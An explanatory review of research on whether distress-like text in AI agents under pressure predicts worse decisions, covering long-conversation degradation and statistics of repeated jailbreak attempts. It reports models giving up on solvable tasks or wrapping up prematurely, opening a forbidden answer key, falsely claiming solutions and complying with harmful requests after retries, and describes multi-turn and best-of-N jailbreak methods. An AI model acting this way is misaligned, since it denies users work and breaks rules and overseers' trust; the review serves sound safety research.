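# Do signs of strain in AI agents under adversarial pressure predict degraded decisions?

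## What counts as strain and as a degraded decision

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents to fix code, answer customers and search records, and a session can last for hours. Users sometimes reject the model's answers repeatedly, insult it, insist on falsehoods, or keep trying to extract instructions it should withhold. Some models then write text that resembles distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, after having its answers repeatedly rejected, ended one reply with "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

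An operator who finds such a line in a log wants to know whether the agent's next decisions will be worse than usual, and whether the line adds anything to what the length and content of the conversation already show. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as strain and what "predict" means.

### How an agent runs

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into probabilities for what comes next. The input text, called the context, includes the instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass, a program called the harness sends the context to the model, which writes a reply or requests a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness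 runs it and adds the result to the context for the next pass.

The model itself keeps nothing between passes. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A conversation continues only because the developer resends the earlier messages or has OpenAI store and reattach them. Either way, OpenAI bills the earlier text as input again. This text can include the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer can pass along but not read.

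Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's behaviour as π_θ(y | c), the probability of an output y given the weights θ and the context c. Past experience can alter later behaviour only by changing c or θ. Because retraining is expensive, most deployed agents run with frozen weights (*Memento-Skills*, 2026), so experience can affect them only through c. Such an agent has no counterpart to the lost sleep that slows a tired person, so waiting does not restore it. If a user abuses the agent on Friday and resumes on Monday, the model receives the same text and has the same probabilities for its reply.

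A fresh context, by contrast, is a restart in which the model sees either none of the earlier conversation or only a chosen summary of it. Without a summary, the restart removes all of the history's influence on a frozen model. Engineers distinguish this reset from compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary and continues the same session. A reset often comes with a handoff note, and a note that mentions six rejected attempts carries some of the pressure into the new context. Files that the agent has half rewritten also stay as they are. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the full session log outside the context, so operators can clear the context without losing the record.

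Some recent systems update their weights while in use. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small model on 109 tasks. Keeping past attempts in context raised the mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. In such an agent, a bad session could have effects that remain after a reset.

A long context can still do harm, even though no reserve runs down. Anthropic's guide describes "context rot", a fall in the accuracy with which models recall material as the context grows. One reason it offers is that every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other, which gives n² pairs for n tokens. This loss depends on the text currently in the context, not on how long the model has been working. Behaviour also doesn't have to get steadily worse with each turn. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the word probabilities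 of several open models differed from those of a stronger reference model at each turn. The gap fluctuated around a stable level, and a reminder of the goal lowered it. The synthetic test ran for only eight turns, so it is weak evidence about sessions of several hundred.

### Pressure and its signs

Adversarial pressure is repeated input meant to make a model fail, yield or break its rules. It includes false claims, insults, attacks and the rejection of correct work. The rejections that Soligo and colleagues used ranged from flat ("No, that's not right. Try again.") to aggressive, disappointed and sarcastic. Many of their puzzles had no solution, so the rejections were true. This affects how to interpret the results, because a true rejection also gives the model information. A model should revise a wrong answer, so changing an answer counts as yielding only if the original was right.

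The most visible sign of strain is what an agent writes. Soligo and colleagues defined emotional distress purely by wording and had a second model score each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In replies that score 1 or 2, the model apologises and goes back to the problem. A sample reply at 5 or 6 reads "Why is my brain struggling?", and at the top of the scale the language becomes incoherent. When another judge model rescored 260 replies, 78% of its ratings fell within one point of the original, which is good enough for a coarse scale.

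Researchers can also ask the model to report its own state. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a standard human questionnaire on negative mood, scored from 10 to 50. They asked the questions in a copy of the conversation so that asking did not alter the original.

An internal reading bypasses the model's words. While a model processes text it computes intermediate numbers, its activations, and a probe is a simple classifier or direction that reads a concept from them. Jhaveri and colleagues built theirs from labelled conversations, taking the difference between the average activations for frustration or desperation and those for calm. The reading for a new reply is its position along that direction. (Adding such a direction to the activations, to see how behaviour changes, is called steering.)

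The remaining signs are behavioural, such as repeating the same failed step or stopping early. In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for a model's habit of wrapping up work prematurely as it nears what it believes is its context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction was not enough, and the engineers turned to resets. Anthropic reported in its account of managed agents that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the habit and that the resets had become "dead weight". A behavioural sign that works on one model may therefore be absent from its successor. Behavioural signs also risk circularity, because giving up on a solvable task is both a sign of strain and a failure. Counting it as both would make the prediction true by definition, so the behaviour has to precede a separate decision.

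The four kinds of sign measure different things. Jhaveri and colleagues found that judged frustration was highest when they rejected answers to ordinary requests, while self-reported negative mood was highest when a hostile partner kept changing the requirements. Their desperation probe peaked in conversations with a user in crisis, where nobody rejected anything. That reading may partly reflect the subject of the conversation rather than how the model was faring. A finding about "strain" is therefore hard to use unless we know which sign was measured.

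### Degraded decisions

A degraded decision is a worse choice than the same model makes on the same question in a fresh context. It can take five forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent botches a calculation that it gets right when it starts afresh. |
| False concession | A user insists three times that a correct date is wrong, and the agent agrees. |
| Unsafe compliance | The agent refuses to write malware, then writes it at the twentieth rewording. |
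| Rule-breaking | Stuck on a puzzle, the agent opens an answer key that its instructions forbid. |
| Needless refusal | The agent gives up on a software fault that it is able to repair. |

In experiments by Jhaveri and colleagues, Gemma wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before turning to the forbidden answer key. They also gave the model chances to claim that it had solved an impossible puzzle. Such a claim would fall somewhere between an error and rule-breaking.

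Comparing a pressured session with a fresh one avoids counting failures that would have happened anyway. Gemma misbehaved on 49% of the opportunities even after seven neutral turns, so the raw failure rate under pressure would greatly overstate the effect of the pressure. The comparison with a fresh session measures the effect of the entire history, including its length, while a comparison with an equally long neutral session isolates the effect of the pressure. Both need repeated runs because a model samples its replies at random, and one bad answer may be due to chance.

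### What "strain predicts failure" can mean

The weakest reading of "predict" is co-occurrence, meaning that sessions with a sign of strain also contain more failures. This would hold even if the agent only ever apologised after deleting the wrong file, when it was too late for the apology to warn anyone.

Precedence also requires the sign to appear before the decision, so a researcher testing for it has to choose in advance when to measure. Jhaveri and colleagues measured signs in the reply just before each chance to misbehave.

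Added information is the most demanding of these claims. Among sessions with the same number of turns and the same number of rejections, those that show the sign must fail at a different rate from the rest. With F for failure, S for the sign, T for turns and R for rejections,

P(F | S, T, R) ≠ P(F | T, R).

An operator can easily count turns and rejections, so a sign of strain that doesn't improve on predictions from those counts has little value for monitoring, even if the text is striking. In the Gemma experiments, the probes still predicted misbehaviour after adjusting for the number of rejections, but ratings of how frustrated the text sounded did not. An early warning sign must also have a known false-alarm rate and work on more than one model.

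### Common cause and mediation

Pressure can cause both signs of strain and errors without one causing the other. Suppose 100 sessions have one rejection each and another 100 have seven. Frustrated text and errors are both more common in the sessions with seven rejections, but within each group, errors are equally common whether or not the session contains frustrated text.

| Sessions | Errors where the text is frustrated | Errors where it is calm |
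|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Seven rejections | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 31 of 70 (44%) | 29 of 130 (22%) |

Over all the sessions, the error rate is twice as high in those with frustrated text. Among sessions with the same number of rejections, it is the same with or without frustrated text. In the terms of *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, the rejections are a confounder, a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but not on the path between them. If rejection put the model into some internal state that then produced errors, that state would be a mediator, a variable on the path, and frustrated text might be an outward sign of it.

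Adjusting for the number of rejections does not show which of these is true. Seven rejections may be polite corrections or tirades, so a sign of strain may still predict errors only because it tracks harshness better than the count does. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, gives the usual test of causation: A causes Y if changing A would change Y. Applying this test to strain means changing the agent's state while keeping the conversation the same, then checking whether its decisions change.

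Whether an operator needs to know the cause depends on what the operator plans to do. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella when it is cloudy with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. The first decision requires only a prediction of rain, but the second depends on whether dancing causes rain. An alarm that calls a person to check the agent's next action is like the umbrella, because it only has to predict errors. In the invented sessions, such an alarm would be of some use to an operator who could not see the rejections, even though frustration caused none of the errors.

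Calming the agent may not prevent its errors. Soligo and colleagues cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% with a little further training. If similar training removed all the frustrated text from the invented sessions, the 60 errors would remain and the alarm would have nothing to detect. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, a paper on the wording of non-experimental studies, describes the general mistake of reporting that one thing "predicts" another and then recommending a change to the first to improve the second.

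A reset falls in between. It rests on the causal claim that removing the history improves the next decision, but it doesn't require that the sign or any state behind it does the damage. A reset can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a paper on prediction in medicine, treats using a model to guide decisions as an intervention in its own right. If every frustrated reply triggered a restart that threw away useful work, the restarts would cause tasks to fail, and the log would seem to show that frustration had predicted the failures.

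### Reliability and welfare

None of this requires a view on whether a model feels anything. Jhaveri and colleagues use "functional welfare" to mean welfare-like dispositions that vary with the model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals, and they treat it as a safety matter whatever the model's moral status. They also answer an objection from Xiao and co-authors, who argue that measures of AI welfare can't be checked from outside, because developers shape both the model and the indicators, and a low score doesn't correspond to any failure that can be observed independently. The objection is a serious one for welfare scores but much weaker for forecasts of errors, because an answer key can show that a forecast was wrong.

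Sceptics about machine emotion can still ask whether signs of strain predict degraded decisions. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", leaving aside whether the model feels them. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the functional claim is too strong. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions while it lasts, whereas each step of a language model's computation has a fixed structure. They think the researchers probably found learned representations of emotion concepts. However, they accept that these representations influence what the model writes, so a representation of desperation could still predict a bad decision. The context also provides some persistence, because an outburst stays in the text and the model rereads it at every later step.

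Conversely, even if models did suffer under insults, a frustration score might still fail to predict errors. The case for sparing them the insults would then have to rest on something other than reliability.

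## Experiments on long conversations without an attacker

A model can become less reliable over a conversation even when the user is polite, cooperative and correct throughout. Extra errors in a hostile session may therefore come from the number of turns, the order in which information arrived or the model's own earlier mistakes, rather than from the hostility. Researchers have measured several of these effects with cooperative users, and their sizes differ widely.

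### Splitting a task across turns

The best-known figure, an average performance loss of 39%, comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into "shards", short pieces that each hold one requirement. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later turns. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn.

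Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including code, database queries, calls to software tools and arithmetic. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations, including the single-message versions used for comparison. The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic. Rewording explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the shards into a single message as a bulleted list. The sharded conversations ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the models often had several tries at a problem instead of one, which should have made the loss smaller.

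Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each format, which let them separate lost ability from lost consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, roughly what the model achieves on a good day, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀(S), U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S),

where S is the set of scores for one instruction. Suppose a model's average falls from 90% to 60%. It might now solve six problems in ten every time and the other four never, which would be a loss of aptitude. Or it might solve nearly all of them on six or seven runs out of ten, which would be a loss of consistency. The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction ended up 50 points apart on average. Turning off the deliberate randomness in both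 the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points.

Runs of the same conversation vary so much that a single transcript in which a model sounds frustrated and then fails is very weak evidence that signs of strain predict failure.

The 39% loss comes from starting work on an incomplete request, not from the length of the conversation, so an operator can't convert it into a rate of decline per turn. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models already did much worse with two shards, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

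### Early answers that anchor later ones

A model that receives only part of a problem often answers anyway and fills the gaps with guesses. On code and arithmetic, conversations scored 31 on average when the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The experiment didn't control when the models answered, so this is only a correlation, and some problems may invite both hasty answers and wrong ones. However, even correct final programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete request, which suggests that the models kept patching old attempts.

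Extra reasoning did not help here. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, which leaves more room for assumptions that the user never made.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They repeated the sharded arithmetic problems but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, leaving the user's messages intact. Accuracy partly recovered, so the model's own replies must cause some of the loss. In the cases that recovered, the original replies had often included an invented detail or faulty reasoning that the model carried forward. In one case, faulty reasoning led a model to declare a solvable problem impossible.

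Huang and colleagues found a milder result in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds each. GPT-5 compared replies written with the full history to replies written with less of it. For three of the four models, one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked about as well as the full text, or better. Placeholders lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. Of the users' later requests, 36.4% needed no history. The earlier replies in the main experiment came from the original logs, so other models had written most of them. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, leaving them out often made little difference to quality.

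Huang and colleagues also looked for errors that a model had copied from earlier in the conversation, which they call context pollution. In one example, a user asked for code using a plotting method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the first program and introduced a bug. A judge model found some kind of pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The researchers then retested the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 errors disappeared. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the errors, not the length of the context. That is convincing for copied errors, but the result was almost inevitable because the filler contained nothing to copy. The retest doesn't show whether length causes other kinds of errors.

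### Long inputs and distraction

Models can also fail to use information that is still in their context. In a summary task by Laban and colleagues, the user adds documents at every turn and the model updates a summary with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations pointed to documents from the latest turn and only 8% each to documents from the second and third turns. Documents from the first turn also received a disproportionate share of citations, so the model neglected those from the middle of the conversation most.

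How much irrelevant text harms a model depends on the task. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment by Du and co-authors in which accuracy fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve every fact they needed. In Ma and Liu's own test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek models retained facts far better than they had expected. They gave the models twelve facts and rules to remember, then up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of distracting and sometimes contradictory text. But recalling a project's code name is easier than reasoning over a long text. The test also asked at every turn for a summary or an answer that depended on the facts, so the models kept restating them near the end of the context.

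The Intent-Eval benchmark provides the best available estimate of how much extra polite turns lower accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of Laban and colleagues' sharded tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task was given in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several. Accuracy fell a further 4.4 points when they added two clarifying questions that didn't change the task, such as the user asking why the number of bags matters in a problem about the cost of onions.

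For four models, Chen and colleagues repeated the insertion up to four times, which adds eight user messages. With the clarifying questions, scores then fell by 8.1 points. In a parallel version, the user proposed a change and withdrew it four times, which also adds eight messages, and scores fell by 20.8 points. Neither version changes the task or the correct answer, so the more than twofold difference in the drop came from what the added messages contained.

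The errors models make after a user withdraws a proposal suggest why. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, and the user suggests changing this to $0.90 and then takes it back. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90. Across ten models, 60% of the new errors after a single withdrawn proposal included the withdrawn content. Chen and colleagues describe this as confusing what someone has mentioned with what is in effect. Adding a proposal and its withdrawal to a single message also lowered accuracy, from 91.7% to 84.2%, so the effect doesn't require several turns.

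A hostile user's false claims and wrong corrections leave similar misleading content in the context. A drop in performance after ten false corrections could come from that content alone. Comparing it with a session of ten polite but irrelevant turns would not rule this out, because those turns don't contain misleading content.

Some distractions do less harm. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, moved side discussions out of 30 programming conversations into separate branches. Response quality rose by 2.5% on average, and by up to 13.2% when the side discussion was far from the main subject.

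### Errors that breed errors

A long task can fail more often than a short one even if the model never gets worse. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps. Long sessions can therefore fail more often than short ones even if the last step is as reliable as the first, so a higher failure rate alone does not show that the model's decisions have degraded.

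Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from this formula and show that real models depart from it. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored each update on its own, so an earlier mistake in the total did not count against later additions.

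To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models a fabricated record of earlier turns, varied the share of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, so length was not the only cause. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is likely after a record full of mistakes.

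Scale nearly removed the effect of conversation length on this simple task, but not the effect of earlier errors. Open models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup dropped the reasoning from earlier turns.

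This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models get just as lost in sharded conversations, but a difference between the tasks probably explains the different results. Each new instruction in the running-total task is complete, so a model can work it out afresh. In a sharded task, the model has to combine many turns and decide which of its earlier assumptions to drop.

Self-conditioning is a confound in any experiment where the user rejects a model's answers. By the eighth attempt at one of Soligo and colleagues' unsolvable puzzles, the context holds seven failed answers. A model without reasoning might do worse on the next problem because of those failures, even if the user had pointed them out kindly. A fair control would keep the same seven wrong answers and change only the tone of the replies to them.

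### Fading instructions and drift that levels off

An instruction given at the start of a conversation can lose influence as more text follows it. If that instruction sets an agent's goal, the agent may gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. *Drift No More?*, an October 2025 paper by Dongre and colleagues, is the main evidence against the common assumption that this drift grows for as long as the conversation does.

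In their writing task the model rewrites a passage again and again in exactly three bullet points, in formal academic prose and within a word limit. The user meanwhile asks for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, then further departures of the same kind. The gap they measure at each turn, between the model's word probabilities (q) and those of the reference model, GPT-4.1 (p), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

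D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)],

which is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they come apart. They model its course as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t.

Here g is the systematic tendency of the divergence to rise or fall from its current level, η is bounded random variation, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g pulls the divergence down when it is high and up when it is low, the divergence settles into a band around an equilibrium D*. The width of the band depends on how large η can be.

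Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium, D*, by fitting a straight line, ΔD = a + bD, to the change in D from each turn to the next and finding where the line crosses zero, at D = −a/b. All the slopes were negative, which they interpreted as a restoring force. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the original instructions lowered the equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lower it.

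The fitted lines are weaker evidence than they look. If the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, with no force acting on it, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one and the slope b would be near −1. The fitted b is −1.05 for the 70B model and −2.44 for the 8B model with reminders. Taken literally, the second value would mean ever wider swings. Eight turns are too few to estimate b reliably, but the data do show that drift had no strong upward trend over those turns.

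A second experiment, closer to the work agents do, used τ-bench, a test in which a tool-using agent helps a customer with tasks such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. Dongre and colleagues measured whether the model playing the customer kept to its assigned goal and character. Divergence again stayed within a narrow range. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in three open models, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The experiment did not test the agent, so it does not show whether agents keep to their goals.

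A model can also be stable but wrong, as when it breaks the word limit at every turn, and GPT-4.1's probabilities are only a stand-in for correct behaviour. This makes the paper easier to reconcile with the large losses found elsewhere. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage was present at two shards, and in Chen and colleagues', the first pair of extra messages did more harm than any later pair. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up and then roughly levelled off. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, and one model, Llama, kept getting worse at every turn. But an early drop followed by a much flatter stretch fits most of these results better than a steady decline does.

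### How far the losses have shrunk

Chen and colleagues reused the 2025 tasks, so their results allow a rough comparison across model generations. Each cell gives the percentage correct when the whole task was in one message, followed by the percentage correct when it was spread over several turns.

| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025 test) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026 test) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 test) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026 test) |
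|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97 → 73 | 96 → 93 | 78 → 66 | 97 → 88 |
| Arithmetic | 92 → 71 | 95 → 77 | 85 → 70 | 95 → 65 |
| Database queries | 93 → 46 | 94 → 43 | 94 → 35 | 94 → 42 |
| Tool calls | 95 → 63 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 33 | 95 → 51 |

On code, GPT-5.6 Luna avoids most of the loss seen in GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain the improvement. The other three rows show no comparable gain, but the 2026 test was stricter. It scored only the final answer, while the 2025 test accepted a correct answer at any turn. It also capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, including hidden reasoning, which may have held back models that normally reason at length. These differences could obscure real progress on databases and tool calls.

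The gain on code is also not reliable for every model. After two clarifying questions about the name of the function it had to write, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 88% to 58%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 93% to 92%.

Results from other 2026 tests were mixed. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had simulated users reveal, revise and sometimes redirect their requests mid-conversation, and still found substantial drops in performance across model families. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can use evidence from earlier in a long history, before and after the harness compacts it. GPT-5 stayed correct through all three stages of the conversation on 76 of 100 questions, while several open models deteriorated sharply. Some of GPT-5's stability may come from searching the record, since it used a retrieval tool in a quarter of its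 recorded calls after compaction. An operator can still count that as reliability, but it is the reliability of the model and its tools together.

The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from all of these comparisons. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does include GPT-6 Astra. It has models continue real conversations and checks their replies for unwanted habits such as a flattering tone. GPT-6 Astra failed 24% of the checks, the second-lowest rate among 16 models. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening turns but eleventh over whole conversations, so good behaviour at the start did not guarantee good behaviour later. However, each check in the longer test covers several replies, which gives a model more chances to fail, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of conversation length.

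## Experiments with repeated attacks: wear or simply more tries

When a model refuses a harmful request nine times and complies on the tenth, the repeated refusals may have weakened it, or the tenth try may have worked only because models sample their replies at random and there were ten tries. If repeated refusals weaken a model, the tenth request is more likely to succeed than the first, and signs of strain might show how far the weakening has gone. Otherwise, every try carries the same risk and an operator only needs to count them.

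Most of the evidence comes from research on jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one try succeeds. A second model usually judges whether a reply counts as a success.

### What more tries do on their own

Suppose that every try at a request succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

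1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% over ten tries and 87% over a hundred, even though the model is as resistant at the end as at the start.

Wear would make the chance rise. Let h_j be the chance that try j succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within k tries is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_k).

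If the chance of success, h, starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each try, it reaches 11% on the tenth, and at least one of the ten tries succeeds 49% of the time. A constant chance of 6.5% also gives 49%, so the total doesn't show whether the chance rose. To tell the two apart, researchers need the success rate at each try among the requests that have not yet succeeded.

Even that rate can mislead, because some requests are much easier than others. If 50 of 100 requests succeed on 20% of tries and the other 50 on only 1%, the average chance on the first try is 10.5%. By the tenth try, most of the easy requests have already succeeded. About 7 of them remain, alongside 46 hard ones, and the average chance has fallen to 3.4%, even though the chance for each request hasn't changed. A falling rate therefore doesn't rule out wear. A rising rate would be stronger evidence of wear,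 since the average can't rise this way if the chance for each request stays fixed.

A cleaner test makes the same number of tries at the same requests but starts each try in a fresh context. If ten tries in one conversation succeed more often than ten fresh ones, the reason may be that the attacker can read each refusal and write a better message next time. A further comparison controls for this by letting the attacker remember the earlier refusals while the model starts afresh. Any advantage that the single conversation still has must come from the text in the model's context. The cause could be the accumulated refusals, the length of the text, or a partial answer that the model gave earlier and now builds on, much as early errors lead to later ones in ordinary long tasks.

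### How far independent tries go

In 2024, Hughes and co-authors attacked several leading models many times per request, with each try independent of the others. The average success rate kept rising with more tries, but more slowly than it would if every try had the same chance of success. Its negative logarithm followed a power law, roughly ak⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of tries and the constants a and b depend on the model.

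Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They reanalyzed results for 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and found that the success rate for each request taken separately did follow 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average climbed slowly because a minority of requests had a tiny p and kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception that supports this explanation. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so none was very hard for it, and its average rose faster than a power law.

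The attempts were independent by design, so the fit for single requests is expected. More usefully, the results show that a model can seem to weaken slowly over thousands of attempts without changing.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the same idea into a forecast. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. After j − 1 failures, the expected chance on the next try is

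α / (α + β + j − 1),

which falls as failures accumulate. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, it is 9.1% on the first try, 2.8% on the eleventh and 0.4% on the hundred-and-first. The share of requests that survive N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ.

They fitted the curve to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000. The mean error across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.66 percentage points. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the predicted rate was 74.3% and the actual rate was 75.2%. A simpler method, which plugs each request's observed success rate into the constant-chance formula, predicted 63.4%, partly because it assumes that a request that failed on all of the first 100 tries can never succeed. The number of tries can also change which attack has the higher success rate. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one that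 succeeded less often on a single try had the higher success rate by the fifteenth.

This kind of curve gives a baseline for judging claims of wear. If repeated tries within one conversation succeed no more often than the same number of fresh tries, wear is not needed to explain the result.

Independent tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Feng and colleagues treat the attacker, the model and the judge as a single random draw, because a judge model may give different verdicts on repeated readings. If a judge wrongly counted 2% of harmless refusals as successful attacks, independently each time, ten tries would produce at least one false success for about 18% of requests.

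Results from rerunning whole conversations also fit a mixture of easy and hard cases. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 prewritten attacks, each two to six turns long, and ran each one up to ten times. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded within one, five and ten runs, according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

| Model | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs |
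|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 93% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 83% | 96% | 97% |

If every attack had the average chance of success on each run, more than 99% would have succeeded within five runs on every model. Retries help a great deal, but the gains soon shrink because the remaining attacks rarely work. The success rates are also uncertain because they depend on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini counted 27% of single runs as successes, while Llama Guard counted 83%.

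### Attacks that continue over several turns

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) makes the clearest claim of wear, that long interactions appear to "erode the target model's defensive mechanisms over time." Its automated attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 35% of requests when it had one turn and on 86% when it had up to five turns in the same conversation.

If five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, all five would fail 12% of the time, so at least one would succeed 88% of the time. That is slightly more than the attack achieved, so erosion isn't needed to explain the result.

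An effect of the conversation isn't ruled out either. With a 35% average success rate, five independent tries could reach at most 88%, and only if all the requests were equally easy. At the other extreme, if 35% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, five tries would still give 35%. In the MultiBreak runs, five tries at Llama 3.1 8B fell well short of the equal-difficulty figure. So the conversation may have helped AutoAdv somewhat, but the attacker's rewriting of its message after every refusal may also have helped. Running the same attacker for five turns with the model's history cleared each time would have separated the two effects.

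Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker against four small open models and tested it on 543 harmful requests per model. Their paper, *PsychJail*, gives more detail because it reports success turn by turn. On each model, the median successful attack succeeded on turn 1. Most successes therefore came before the model had refused anything, so wear could not have caused them.

From the cumulative figures one can work out the success rate at each turn among the requests that had not yet succeeded:

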